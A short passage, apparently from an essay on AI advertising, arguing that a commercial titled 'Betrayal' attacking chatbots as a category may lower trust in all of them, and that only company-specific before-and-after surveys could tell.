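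Commercials that attack a whole product category can also backfire. A viewer who had never used Claude may have learned from "Betrayal" mainly that chatbots can't be trusted. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about each company by name before and after such a campaign, because surveys about AI in general can't show whether trust in Claude rose while trust in the others fell, or whether trust in all of them fell.
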